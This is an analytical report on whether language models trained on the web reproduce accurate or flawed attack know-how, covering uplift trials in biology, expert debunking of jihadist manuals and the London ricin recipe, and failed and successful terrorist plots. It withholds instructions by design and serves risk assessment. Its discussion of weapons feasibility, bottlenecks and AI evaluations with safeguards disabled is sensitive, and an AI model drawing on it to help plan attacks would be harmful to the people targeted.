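# How accurate is the harmful know-how that language models absorb from the open web?

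## What counts as accurate harmful know-how

Language models are computer programs that produce text after being trained on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the open web. Some of that writing bears on how to hurt people, and it comes from two very different sources. Popular attack manuals are guides to weapons and sabotage that extremists and hobbyists wrote for general readers and that others have copied from site to site. Specialists write the technical literature of chemistry, biology, engineering and computing for one another, nearly always for ordinary purposes. Governments and AI companies want to know how much a chatbot would help someone planning an attack. Whether its answers resemble the manuals or the literature matters because wrong instructions might not help at all.

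*Harmful know-how* is knowledge of how to carry out an attack or make a weapon, as opposed to knowledge that such things exist. This report gives experts' verdicts on harmful instructions and the numbers behind them. It leaves out the instructions and the details of their mistakes, because describing the mistakes could help someone correct them. Researchers hold back for similar reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, scientists who study AI and weapons often test people on harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and sometimes withhold their results. The public record is therefore less complete than what researchers know.

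### Four standards

People who call a set of instructions accurate may mean any of four things:

1. *Truth*: each statement in it is true.
2. *Completeness*: nothing that the reader needs is missing.
3. *Feasibility*: a novice, meaning a person without training in the field, could carry it out.
4. *Effect*: the result would do the harm that its maker intended.

A bread recipe shows how the first three differ. Every line can be true while the rising time is missing. Even with the rising time included, a first-time baker may not know when the dough feels right. Biological weapons are the clearest case of the gap between feasibility and effect. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points out that a biological agent is not yet a weapon. Its makers still have to process it, produce it in quantity and find a way to spread it,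 and each stage requires different skills. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed at intermediate stages.

A text also doesn't have to be wholly true to work. A *critical error* is a mistake that makes the whole plan fail, however good the rest is. A manual with a dozen mistakes can still work if none of them is critical. Instructions are *operationally sound* if they are correct and complete enough that a person with a stated level of skill would succeed by following them. The definition has to include skill level because the same page can be sound for a trained chemist and useless to a novice.

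A source can be right about most individual statements and still rarely give a correct procedure. Suppose a procedure rests on 20 statements, all of which must be right, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that the whole procedure is right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. So a source that would score 90% on an exam would give a correct procedure roughly one time in eight. For the whole procedure to have an even chance of being right, each statement would need a 96.6% chance of being right. For the procedure to have a 90% chance, each statement would need about 99.5%.

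Real instructions will break most of the assumptions behind this calculation. If only five of the 20 statements are critical, the chance of success rises from 12% to 59%. If mistakes cluster in some texts and leave others clean, more than 12% of texts will be entirely correct. A reader who catches and fixes half of the mistakes raises the accuracy of each statement from 90% to 95%, and the chance that all 20 are right from 12% to 36%. An expert might fix more than half, but a novice would probably fix far fewer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that AI-generated laboratory protocols can contain critical errors that a non-expert would be unable to identify.

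Early chatbot testing produced results consistent with this calculation. After outside testers probed GPT-4, a 2023 model that later ones have long overtaken, OpenAI reported that longer responses were more likely to contain inaccuracies, and that requests for multi-step instructions were more likely to get vague or wrong answers.

### Tacit knowledge

Even a text without mistakes is incomplete, because some skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to put into words. Terrorism researchers often make this point with two Greek terms. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, contrasts *techne*, technical knowledge that a writer can set down in a manual, with *mētis*, the practical skill that comes from doing the thing. Kenney argues that the internet spreads techne well but mētis poorly.

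Mētis is also local. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), based on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, describes two September 11 hijackers who had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia but found it daunting to rent an apartment in southern California, let alone learn English and complete pilot training. On this view, more accurate manuals would change less than one might think, since the reader still has to practise, and practice exposes a plotter to the police.

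How much tacit knowledge a language model could supply depends on the kind. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides it into categories. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, and a chatbot can do little to convey it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of adjustments to a procedure that people could write down but mostly have not. Communal knowledge draws on several kinds of expertise. A model trained on text from many disciplines might convey a good deal of the weak and communal kinds.

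Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that analysts who reason this way have reduced tacit knowledge to a set of laboratory tips. Much personal skill is unconscious, so the people who have it can't describe it, and some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. The main evidence is historical. A Soviet institute sent a factory in Kazakhstan extensive protocols and samples for producing its anthrax weapon, but production took five years, and the factory's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND. They say that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that models can already put into words what makes a technical project succeed.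 They held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate.

The two pieces of evidence address different questions. The Soviet factory was trying to produce a weapon for a state arsenal, and a small group with smaller aims might need less. The dialogues bear on truth and perhaps completeness, but they didn't test whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory, so feasibility remains an open question. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, complained that scholars understood the concept poorly and defined it in disparate ways. A model can plainly supply some tacit knowledge if the term includes tips that nobody happened to write down, but no text can supply it if the term means only what nobody can put into words.

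### What a model absorbs

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, adjusting its internal settings until it predicts that text well. This rewards the model for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Developers first filter the text to remove duplicates and some dangerous material, but a good deal gets through. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used an automated prompt to label 3 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections. It classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, against 3.9% in FineWeb and 2.1% in C4. Harmful text therefore survives filtering, but these figures don't measure how many attack manuals do. Sexual content made up more than half of the Common Crawl total, and pages about illegal activities of every sort came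 to 0.82%.

Later training shapes how the model uses this material. Human raters reward the answers they prefer, and in subjects where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming, developers reward correct answers directly. Most attack plans can't be checked this way, so any accuracy that later training adds to them presumably carries over from legitimate subjects. Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer, which gives them newer and more specialised pages, along with the same manuals that a person with a search engine would find.

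*Safeguards* include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what users type and what the model returns, and monitoring for misuse. They affect whether a person gets a harmful answer, but have little to do with whether that answer would be correct. A refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the information, so researchers measuring what a model can contribute often use versions with some or all of the safeguards switched off.

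### Uplift

Neves, research manager at Moonshot, which works against violent extremism, told the German broadcaster DW that much of the debate comes down to whether an AI system gives people information they could not have obtained otherwise. *Uplift* measures this as the change in a person's chance of success when they add a model to what they already had. The usual comparison is the *internet-only baseline*, which is how well comparable people do with search engines and websites but no language model.

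*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless procedures that resemble steps in making a virus. The internet-only group, which served as the baseline, could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked language models on the laptops and on the network, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in that group later reported occasional use of AI tools. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

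Uplift can be measured as a difference, *q* − *p*, or as a ratio, *q* / *p*, where *p* is the chance of success with the internet alone and *q* is the chance with the internet and a model. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles a person's chances but adds only one success per hundred attempts, while a rise from 50% to 60% is a ratio of just 1.2 but adds ten. Estimating how many more attacks would succeed requires the difference and a guess at the number of attempts. The ratio is useful for comparing easy tasks with hard ones, but it becomes very large when *p* is close to zero and is undefined when *p* is zero.

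In Hong and colleagues' study, 55.3% of the internet-only group and 68.8% of the group with models succeeded in growing cells, a difference of 13.5 percentage points and a ratio of 1.25. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed the whole core sequence, compared with 5.2% of the group with models, a difference of minus 1.4 points and a ratio of 0.79. Neither result was statistically significant. The second rests on five successes in the internet-only group and four in the group with models, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, is consistent with either a large fall or a large rise.

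A ratio on its own can also mislead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. If that is a ratio of probabilities, 20% accuracy with only the internet would correspond to about 83% with a model. If it is a ratio of odds, which statisticians often report, 20% would correspond to about 51%. Without the underlying scores, a reader cannot tell how accurate the novices with models were.

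The term "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The guidelines add that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a treatment may have no effect or a negative one. Measures of uplift in harmful know-how therefore need to allow for negative values, since a novice who trusts bad advice from a chatbot could end up worse off than one who kept searching.

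### Two rival expectations

One might expect models to repeat *folklore*, meaning flawed instructions that writers copy from text to text and state with confidence. A program that learns to predict text will presumably learn popular mistakes too. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, thought that language models' inaccurate or made-up output posed a risk to terrorists who used them. OpenAI's testers similarly said that GPT-4's factual errors could sabotage or delay an attacker, and that its wrong answers often looked persuasive.

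The other expectation is that models give sound instructions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the internet as "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and suggests that a sufficiently advanced model could guide its user to the reliable part. Anthropic develops such models and knows them well, but that passage is a forecast. The same GPT-4 testing that turned up the persuasive errors gave it some early support. OpenAI reported that testers who used the model finished some research tasks hours sooner than with search engines, without losing accuracy.

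If models repeat folklore, they should make the mistakes found in the manuals and do worse on topics where manuals outnumber technical papers, and novices who use them should do no better than novices with only the internet. If models give sound instructions, specialists should find fewer critical errors in their answers than in the manuals, and novices with a model should produce better plans than novices without one. The outcome depends heavily on how a model resolves conflicts between its sources.

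Both could be true in different fields, or by different standards. A model might get nearly every statement right and still leave out something a novice needs, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that even error-free instructions do not give the reader the skill to use them. A model can also invent a mistake that no manual contains. Such a mistake would hurt a plotter just as much as folklore would, so showing whether a model has learned from the manuals requires comparing its errors with the manuals' errors, not just counting them.

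## What experts found when they checked published attack manuals

To compare a model's mistakes with the manuals' mistakes, we need a record of what the manuals get wrong, and the public record is small. Since the early 2000s, a few terrorism researchers, a chemist and some government scientists have assessed parts of the material, and most of them thought poorly of it. But they applied different standards, and in the published work only the government scientists tested any instructions.

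### The jihadist libraries of the 2000s

The widest survey is by Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*. Stenersen, who worked at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), examined the military training material that al-Qaeda's sympathisers were sharing online, much of which they had gathered into "encyclopaedias". The best known held about 300 Arabic documents, totalling some 10,000 pages, and around 50 books and articles in English. Its web page had received more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. Veterans of the Afghan war had written some of these texts. Others were apparently translations of US Army field manuals, and still others came from hobbyists' explosives "cookbooks" or from internet users with little or no battle experience.

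The manuals varied in quality as much as in authorship. Some individuals produced texts as good as those of the larger jihadist media groups, since both drew on the same old manuals. Others compiled material without knowing enough to judge it, and the results were misleading and "sometimes totally wrong". Stenersen thought this was typical of biological and nuclear topics. Chemical and biological manuals had also grown more ambitious, moving from assassination towards mass killing, but Stenersen treated whether they would work as a separate question. There is no overall verdict on whether the explosives manuals had improved, because that would have required a detailed technical comparison.

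Two FFI scientists gave Stenersen technical help with some of the videos. By January 2007 the survey had found 27 instructional videos made at least partly by militants or their supporters, 23 of them about bombs and explosives. Twenty were notably better than the rest. The Lebanese group Hizballah had made 19 of those and the armed wing of Hamas the other, so al-Qaeda's sympathisers were mostly reposting other people's work. The study examines one set of videos closely and concludes that an amateur probably could not have built the device from them alone, but someone with some experience probably could. Missing information, not false statements, would have stopped the amateur.

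On the jihadist forums that Stenersen read, technical flaws often went unremarked because other members knew no more than the author. Members tended to praise any training material regardless of its quality, and the resident "experts" seemed to have little or no practical experience. One user did complain that a video explained nothing and suited only people with advanced skills. Another worried that a new series of lessons might contain formulas altered to injure whoever followed them. Nothing in the study suggests that this fear was justified, but readers had little basis for judging the lessons.

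Stenersen concluded that the internet was a "pre-school of jihad" rather than a university, and that beginners struggled to pick out the good material because there was so much of it. Anthropic forecasts that a capable model could help its user sort through all this material.

Kenney reached a similar view, mainly through interviews with militants, officials and others. Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concludes that terrorists learn to plan and carry out attacks mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists. This is good evidence about how militants learn, but weak evidence about whether the manuals are correct, since people who have a teacher may ignore an accurate manual.

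Kenney did comment directly on the texts' accuracy at a University of Maryland symposium in 2010, saying that many of the recipes in circulation for bomb-making material were simply incorrect and that in one manual "page after page contain glaring errors" (Capital News Service, 2010). This is much harsher than anything Stenersen wrote about explosives. But Kenney studies terrorism rather than chemistry, and the news agency did not report who had checked the recipes or how many manuals they had read.

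### The ricin trial

Only one well-documented case includes a laboratory test of a circulating recipe. On 5 January 2003 police raided a flat in Wood Green, north London, and found a few raw materials, some equipment and instructions for making poisons that belonged to Kamel Bourgass, an Algerian. Two days later ministers announced that the flat contained traces of ricin, a plant poison. The following month Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, cited the supposed plot at the United Nations as part of his case against Iraq. The flat contained no ricin. Carrell and Whitaker (2005), in *Ricin*, report that scientists at Porton Down, the British government's chemical weapons laboratory, discovered on the day of the announcement that the first test had been a false positive. The public did not learn this for more than two years.

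Bourgass, who had by then killed a police officer during another raid, went on trial with four other men in September 2004. The jury acquitted the four and convicted Bourgass of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives. It could not agree on a charge of conspiracy to murder, according to The Justice Gap's *The ricin ‘terror plot’ that never was*, whose author wrote a book about the case with the jury's foreman.

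Porton Down's separate test of the recipe is better evidence of its quality than the absence of ricin in the flat, because Bourgass might never have finished following the instructions. George Smith, a protein chemist and senior fellow at the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, described the test in The Register's *Renewing the mythology of the London ricin cell* (2007). When the government's scientists followed the recipe, the process destroyed roughly 90% of the active toxin. Smith remarked that the untreated raw material would have been more dangerous. Carrell and Whitaker report trial evidence that the recipes were "all but useless", and Alastair Hay, a professor and authority on toxins, called Bourgass's efforts "incredibly amateurish and unlikely to succeed".

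By contrast, the prosecution's lead barrister told the jury that experts considered the recipes credible, that experiments showed they worked, and that they were "scientifically viable and potentially deadly". Smith (2005) quotes this in *Playtime Recipes for Poisons* to ridicule it.

Both descriptions could fit the same laboratory result. If a tenth of the toxin survived, the recipe yielded something poisonous, and a lawyer could call that working. But the experts were scathing about whether anyone could have hurt people with the product, which is the standard of effect, the last of the four in the previous section. Hay's report was so critical of one alleged plan for using the poison that the prosecution dropped the claim. The jury's verdicts are not a finding about the recipe either way, because the charges concerned what the men had agreed to do.

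This evidence is weak partly because the test result reached the public through people with a side in the argument. Smith was campaigning against what he saw as hysteria, and the barrister wanted a conviction. Prosecutors elsewhere have also exaggerated what an amateur had achieved. In an American case involving a different plant toxin, prosecutors said the FBI had recovered between 1,000 and 2,000 lethal doses from a man's apartment. The judge found they "never had any reliable basis" for saying so, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024).

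### How errors spread

The origin of Bourgass's notes mattered to the case as much as their quality. The prosecution hoped to show they came from al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan, and Porton Down's scientists argued that the notes shared a "common origin and progression" with papers a journalist had picked up in Kabul. The defence asked Duncan Campbell, an investigative journalist and expert witness on computing, to look for another source.

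In *Scare stories about terrorist threat blown away*, Campbell recounts finding that a list of chemicals in the notes was an exact copy of pages on a website in Palo Alto, California. After Campbell showed this, the prosecution gave up the Afghan connection. The prosecution had also tried to introduce a manual that the US government had presented as al-Qaeda's own, but the manual's ricin recipe was a direct translation from a 1988 American book. Campbell thinks the government's scientists went wrong because they compared the notes with too few documents. They had never heard of one poisons handbook that had been on the internet since 1998.

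Smith, who had given Campbell copies of two American originals from the 1980s, explained in The Register how to recognise versions copied from them. Anonymous copyists made trivial changes as they passed the recipes on. These changes were too small to hide the common origin, but they differed from copy to copy, so a careful reader could tell one line of copies from another. Scholars of medieval manuscripts reason similarly that if two copies share a peculiar mistake, one scribe probably copied from the other, or both copied from the same source.

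The clearest example is some advice about using poisons in the 1988 book. According to Smith, the book's author made it up. About fifteen years later it appeared in another language in the notes from the London flat, held by a man with no apparent connection to the author. Expert witnesses at the trial dismissed the method of attack it was supposed to make possible. A second recipe in the notes derived from the same book. Smith, who regarded it as nonsense, says in The Register that several people had independently translated it for jihadist documents.

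This is folklore in the sense defined earlier. People can copy an instruction into a hundred documents without testing it, so the number of documents containing it is weak evidence of how many people have found that it works. Repetition can still make an untested instruction look well supported to a language model.

People who copy manuals occasionally correct errors. Stenersen describes a group that retyped badly photocopied volumes from the Afghan war, corrected some mistakes and added pictures. But few people seem to have done this. Stenersen also found no strong interest on the forums in improving explosives formulas, and many "new" manuals were old texts in a more attractive design. One online instructor assured students that the lesson contained only what the enemy had known for more than 20 years.

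Analysts can also pass on errors. In February 2007 a Dutch counterterrorism agency published a report on jihadists' use of the internet that cited an online manual for using a biological toxin as a weapon. Smith had debunked the manual in 2005, and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that it was either a hoax or a primitive misunderstanding. Its author, in Smith's words, "profoundly and obviously does not know what he is doing". The citation would have looked like a government endorsement to anyone who learned of the manual from the Dutch report.

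### Instructions that work

The same copying also spreads sound instructions. Much of the material in Stenersen's survey came from English-language open sources, including US Army field manuals. Armies write these manuals for soldiers to use, so the originals are presumably reliable on the subjects they cover, though a translator could introduce mistakes. An average accuracy for a collection that mixes army manuals with amateurs' inventions would be misleading. The chance of picking a good text for the task matters more to a reader, and it depends on the subject.

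A manual's accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. *Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP's Inspire and ISIS' Rumiyah* (Reed and Ingram, 2017), written for a Europol conference, compares the how-to sections of two English-language magazines, *Inspire*, from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, and *Rumiyah*, from Islamic State. *Inspire* offered a mix of simple and sophisticated methods, while *Rumiyah* kept mainly to simple ones, many of which *Inspire* had covered years earlier. The simplest attacks need almost no technical knowledge, so there is little room for error in a manual. Police have cited *Inspire*'s technical advice in connection with many successful and foiled attacks, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

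Conway, Parker and Looney describe the dispute over whether such magazines matter in *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*. In 26 issues of three magazines, they found 43 instructional guides, 34 of them in *Inspire*. Bomb-making was the largest category, with 13 guides. *Inspire*'s bomb-making guides averaged almost 32 instructional pictures each, which the researchers think can only have helped readers follow them. They did not check whether the instructions were right. Because pictures can also make a wrong instruction clearer, the count is evidence of how hard the editors worked at teaching rather than how well they knew the subject.

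Sceptics, as Conway and colleagues describe them, agree with Kenney that practice is essential and add that the instructions online are full of mistakes. For the claim about mistakes, the review cites Stenersen (2013), *Bomb-Making for Beginners*, a study of a course that ran on a jihadist forum in April and May 2011. The study is a poor source for this claim because, according to its abstract, it differs from earlier studies in not focusing on the quality of recipes. It describes how online jihadists tried to help others learn, and found that such courses attracted wide interest but had few active participants. The review also attributes the "pre-school" verdict to this study, but it appears in the 2008 article, which was too cautious about explosives to support the sceptics' argument.

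Those who disagree cite real plots. According to Conway and colleagues, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2014 that people involved in at least seven of the ten attacks planned in the UK since *Inspire* first appeared had read the magazine, and that it had "significantly enhanced the capability" of the plotters in four of the ten. MI5 had access to suspects' computers and secret intelligence, so its judgement deserves weight. But "capability" covers more than the accuracy of instructions. It could include the choice of a simpler method, which would make a plot more likely to succeed whether or not the instructions were accurate.

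The two sides may also be describing different texts. Stenersen's survey covered material that was online by 2007, some of it written in the 1980s. *Inspire* began in 2010, and its editors wrote for beginners and chose what to include, so criticisms of the older libraries may not apply to it. At the Maryland symposium, Kenney predicted that better access to technology would eventually give extremists more accurate material. "The case could simply be that these terrorists don't have their act together yet," Kenney said, according to Capital News Service.

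Gary LaFree, who directed a research consortium at the university with a database of more than 87,000 terrorist acts, raised a different objection on the same occasion. He said easy access to sensitive information is a continuing problem even when the information is inaccurate, because open societies are especially vulnerable to its misuse. Capital News Service reported his point only briefly, but a hypothetical example supports a version of it. If 100 people attempt something with good instructions and 10% succeed, while 1,000 attempt it with bad instructions that anyone can find and 2% succeed, the good instructions lead to 10 successes and the bad ones to 20.

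However, the argument holds only if the bad instructions attract many more attempts, which isn't obvious. Reed and Ingram argue that instructions have little value to a terrorist group unless it first persuades people that violence is justified and urgent. They note that a typical issue had 40 to 50 pages, of which only a handful gave practical advice and most of the rest were persuasion. If they are right, the number of attempts depends mainly on the propaganda, and the accuracy of the instructions affects how many of those attempts succeed. Bad instructions can also cause harm when an attempt fails, for instance by injuring the person who follows them or a neighbour.

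### How much weight the verdicts can bear

The samples are small. If an expert picked five manuals at random from a large collection and found all five unsound, as many as 45% of the collection could still be sound, at the usual 95% confidence level. The expert would have to find 59 unsound manuals in a row to conclude that fewer than 5% were sound. None of the published debunkings covers nearly that many, and nobody chose the texts at random. Smith examined notes and manuals that had already caused public alarm, including those of a man who had failed to make the poison he wanted. Copying weakens the evidence further, because two manuals derived from the same American book provide less information than two independent ones.

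The graders also knew they were grading attack manuals, which could have biased their judgement. A chemist will probably expect nonsense from a terrorist's notebook, while a police scientist might expect a threat. A fairer test would mix extracts from manuals and textbooks, remove signs of their source, and have at least two specialists grade them separately. The published appraisals describe no such precautions.

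The two most outspoken graders, Smith and Campbell, were not independent of each other. Smith gave Campbell source material and thanks him in *Playtime Recipes for Poisons* for "indispensable" help, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than two. Both had also publicly disputed the official account of the terrorist threat. Their case about the origin of the notes was still strong, because anyone could compare the documents and the prosecution backed down. Their judgement that the recipes were worthless rests more on their authority, except where Porton Down's experiment supports it.

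Secrecy probably skews the public record towards bad manuals. Experts who find that a manual is nonsense can say so, and may reassure people by doing it, while those who find that one works have good reason to keep quiet. Such secrecy has kept what may be the most careful appraisal of all from the public. Jihadica's *New Study of Jihadi WMD Chatter* (2009), a blog post by one of Stenersen's colleagues at FFI, mentions that Stenersen and the institute's scientists had assessed the quality and effectiveness of many recipes for weapons of mass destruction from the forums. Their report is exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders don't know what they concluded.

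Experts have also checked some kinds of manual more than others. Most of the detailed public debunking concerns poisons, although manuals on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons made up a very small share of the jihadist training material that Stenersen surveyed. Explosives come next, but the verdicts on them are more general and less consistent. Of the 43 magazine guides that Conway and colleagues counted, seven dealt with information technology and four with guns. Published checks of such material are hard to find, as are checks of instructions for breaking into computers or sabotaging infrastructure.

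Similar assessments from the 2020s are also scarce, particularly of videos and of material that extremists share through messaging apps. The verdicts above cover material available online between roughly 2000 and 2016. A model trained on a recent copy of the web will have absorbed many of the same texts, along with whatever people have added, corrected or invented since.

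## What the records of amateur plots show about bad instructions

An expert can show that a manual is wrong without knowing whether its errors caused any attack to fail. To find that out, a researcher needs to know what the plotter read, what they then did and what went wrong. There is a long public record of attacks and plots from before chatbots, and several databases now count them. But there is much better information in that record about whether a plot failed than about why it failed.

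### Four classes of failure

Most of the causes fit into four broad classes:

- *Wrong information*: the instructions were false or left out something essential, so a careful reader would still have failed.
- *Poor execution*: the instructions were good enough, but the plotter carried them out badly.
- *Lack of materials*: the plotter couldn't get what the plan required.
- *Detection*: police, an informant or a member of the public put a stop to it.

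Whether a failure counts as wrong information or poor execution depends on the reader's skill. If a manual omits a step that any chemist would know to add, a chemist who leaves it out has made an error of execution, while a novice who does the same was given wrong information.

Poor execution can also lead to arrest. In the article for the National Institute of Justice, Kenney describes training camps that make students wait until the last day to fire a weapon or set off a bomb, because practice attracts attention. The students leave with little experience and make mistakes that observant police officers notice. A court would record an arrest, although the trouble began with those mistakes.

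Bad instructions can lead to an arrest too. RANE (2006), a private intelligence firm, observed that online manuals told jihadists to watch their targets but didn't teach them how to do it unnoticed. It thought this omission had exposed many of them. RANE gave examples rather than a count, so its article is weak evidence of how often this happened, but the mechanism is plausible. A plotter who buys inferior materials to avoid suspicion may also end up with a weapon that doesn't work, and that failure could be placed in three of the four classes.

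### Six well-known cases

The table covers four plots that failed and two attacks that succeeded after at least some online self-teaching.

| Case | Source of the know-how | Outcome | Class of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 21 July 2005 | Probably training in Pakistan | Four bombs failed to explode | Wrong information or poor execution; never settled in public |
| London and Glasgow, June 2007 | Unclear | Two car bombs failed; an attack on an airport killed only one of the attackers | Poor execution, in Kenney's view |
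| Times Square, New York, May 2010 | A few days' training with the Pakistani Taliban | Car bomb failed to explode | Probably poor execution |
| Cologne, June 2018 | Online instructions and contacts linked to Islamic State | Police arrested the plotter before any attack | Detection |
| Oslo, July 2011 | Mostly online self-teaching | Bomb killed eight people | None |
| Boston, April 2013 | *Inspire* magazine, possibly with help | Two bombs killed three people | None |

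The four men who attacked London's transport network on 21 July 2005 told the jury that their bombs were deliberate fakes, meant as a protest against the Iraq war. Prosecutors replied that the passengers had been lucky, and the jury convicted all four of conspiracy to murder. The verdict established that the men intended to kill, but the jury did not have to decide whether they had bad instructions or followed good ones badly, because they were guilty either way.

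Two weeks earlier, four suicide bombers had attacked the same network, killing 52 people and themselves. Two of them had trained in Pakistan, and the leader of the 21 July group had also travelled there. If the two groups learned much the same things, the second group more likely failed because of poor execution than bad instructions. However, little is publicly known about what either group learned.

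Kenney contrasts the successful July 2005 bombers, whom he calls petty criminals, with the medical doctors behind the June 2007 attacks, who lacked the earlier group's bomb-making skills. One of the two men who carried out the 2007 attacks was an engineer, which sharpens the contrast because he had technical training as well as a good education. Kenney doesn't say where the group got its instructions or whether anyone checked them, so the lack of skill he describes could include having wrong information. The surviving attacker said at his trial that he had meant only to frighten people, but the jury didn't believe him.

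Faisal Shahzad, who left a car bomb in Times Square that failed to explode, pleaded guilty and told the judge about his training in Pakistan. Before his sentencing, the FBI built and detonated its own version to show the harm a working bomb would have done. The test showed what specialists could do with the general plan, but it couldn't show whether Shahzad had been taught badly or had failed to learn what he was taught.

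A man in Cologne had already produced a small amount of ricin when police raided his flat, and a German court later convicted him and his wife. He had got further than Bourgass did in London. His instructions must have been accurate enough to yield some of the poison, but because he was arrested, nobody knows whether he could have hurt anyone with it.

The two successful attacks show that online material can be enough for at least some people to build a working bomb. Anders Breivik, who bombed government offices in Oslo before shooting 69 people dead on the island of Utøya, described in a diary how he taught himself. He spent nearly three months making the bomb at a rented farm, which gave him time to practise and correct his mistakes. The Boston case is less clear. The Heritage Foundation's *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11* recounts that the bombs there killed three people and injured hundreds.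 The surviving bomber told investigators that he and his brother had used *Inspire*, but federal prosecutors argued in a 2014 court filing that the brothers would have struggled to make such devices without training or help. The authorities have never publicly identified a helper.

These cases only partly fit Kenney's view that militants learn mainly through practice and teachers. Two of the failures followed in-person training, or probably did, while both successes drew on online material. But six famous cases that weren't picked at random can't establish a rate.

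Successful plots can also involve mistakes. In the National Institute of Justice interview *How Terrorists Learn*, Kenney says that the Madrid bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of July 2005 were full of basic errors and "sheer sloppiness". The errors evidently didn't stop the attacks. The Madrid group also needed instructions less than most, because a former miner gave it access to explosives and several members had contacts and experience from drug trafficking.

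### Groups with money and scientists

Trained scientists should be able to spot many of the errors in a manual. If wrong information were the main obstacle, groups that employed scientists should have overcome it.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, had more money and staff than any other such group. Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, reports that it recruited 300 scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about a dozen people. The cult's resources therefore enabled it to make a chemical weapon, but Bergen stresses that the attack killed far fewer people than it could have in that location.

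The cult's other programmes went worse. It hoped to buy a nuclear device, and one of its leaders made eight trips to Russia in 1994 and noted in his diary that the cult would pay up to $15 million. It never obtained any nuclear material there, so this programme clearly failed for lack of materials. Its biological attacks also failed. RAND (2024) attributes the failure of an attempt with botulinum toxin to "a lack of understanding of the bacterium". Pita and Gunaratna, also writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, point to problems in the cult's anthrax attempt with both the material and the means of spreading it.

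None of these accounts attributes failure to a faulty manual. But if RAND is right, 300 scientists could still lack specific knowledge they needed, perhaps because few had worked with the organism. Better information might have helped the cult with that organism, though it would not have given it a nuclear device.

Al-Qaeda's military chief and Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, launched the group's anthrax programme in May 1999 after studying reputable Western biomedical books and publications. Al-Zawahiri did not expect reading to be enough. In a message that Pita and Gunaratna quote, he wrote that looking for a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

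The programme's budget was $2,000 to $4,000. The group's first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain what the programme needed and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree. In October 2001 the American-led invasion of Afghanistan forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar. The successor then asked an associate's relative at a microbiology institute in Indonesia for help, but the relative refused. Malaysian police arrested the successor that December.

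Lack of materials held the programme back, and the invasion ended it before anyone could find out whether the work would have succeeded. Its written information was probably the soundest part. Sources disagree about how close it came to a weapon. Bergen calls al-Qaeda's weapons research "strictly an amateur affair", but according to Pita and Gunaratna, an official American commission concluded in 2005 that the biological programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought.

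Lack of knowledge played a clearer part in Iraq. In 2007 al-Qaeda's branch there added a toxic industrial chemical to more than a dozen bombs. The attacks sickened hundreds of people, but the blasts caused most of the deaths. Bergen says the group gave up the method partly because its members never understood how to make it especially deadly. He also credits American forces and the CIA with hunting down the bomb makers and restricting the supply of the chemical. He doesn't say how much each of the three causes contributed, and it would probably be hard to determine.

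Small cells without specialists depend more on whatever instructions they can find. Pita and Gunaratna say that the jihadist manuals online hardly cover biological agents and offer "useless procedures" for a few toxins. This agrees with the verdicts on the poison recipes from the London flat. A cell that relied on such texts might well fail because the information was wrong, but it would probably also lack materials and skill.

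### What the databases count

Until recently, researchers had little evidence beyond individual cases. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, found no major published study of failed attacks and no attempt in the unclassified literature to compile a comprehensive list of them. *Pick Your POICN* describes a similar gap in research on terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where most scholars have relied on theory or a handful of prominent cases.

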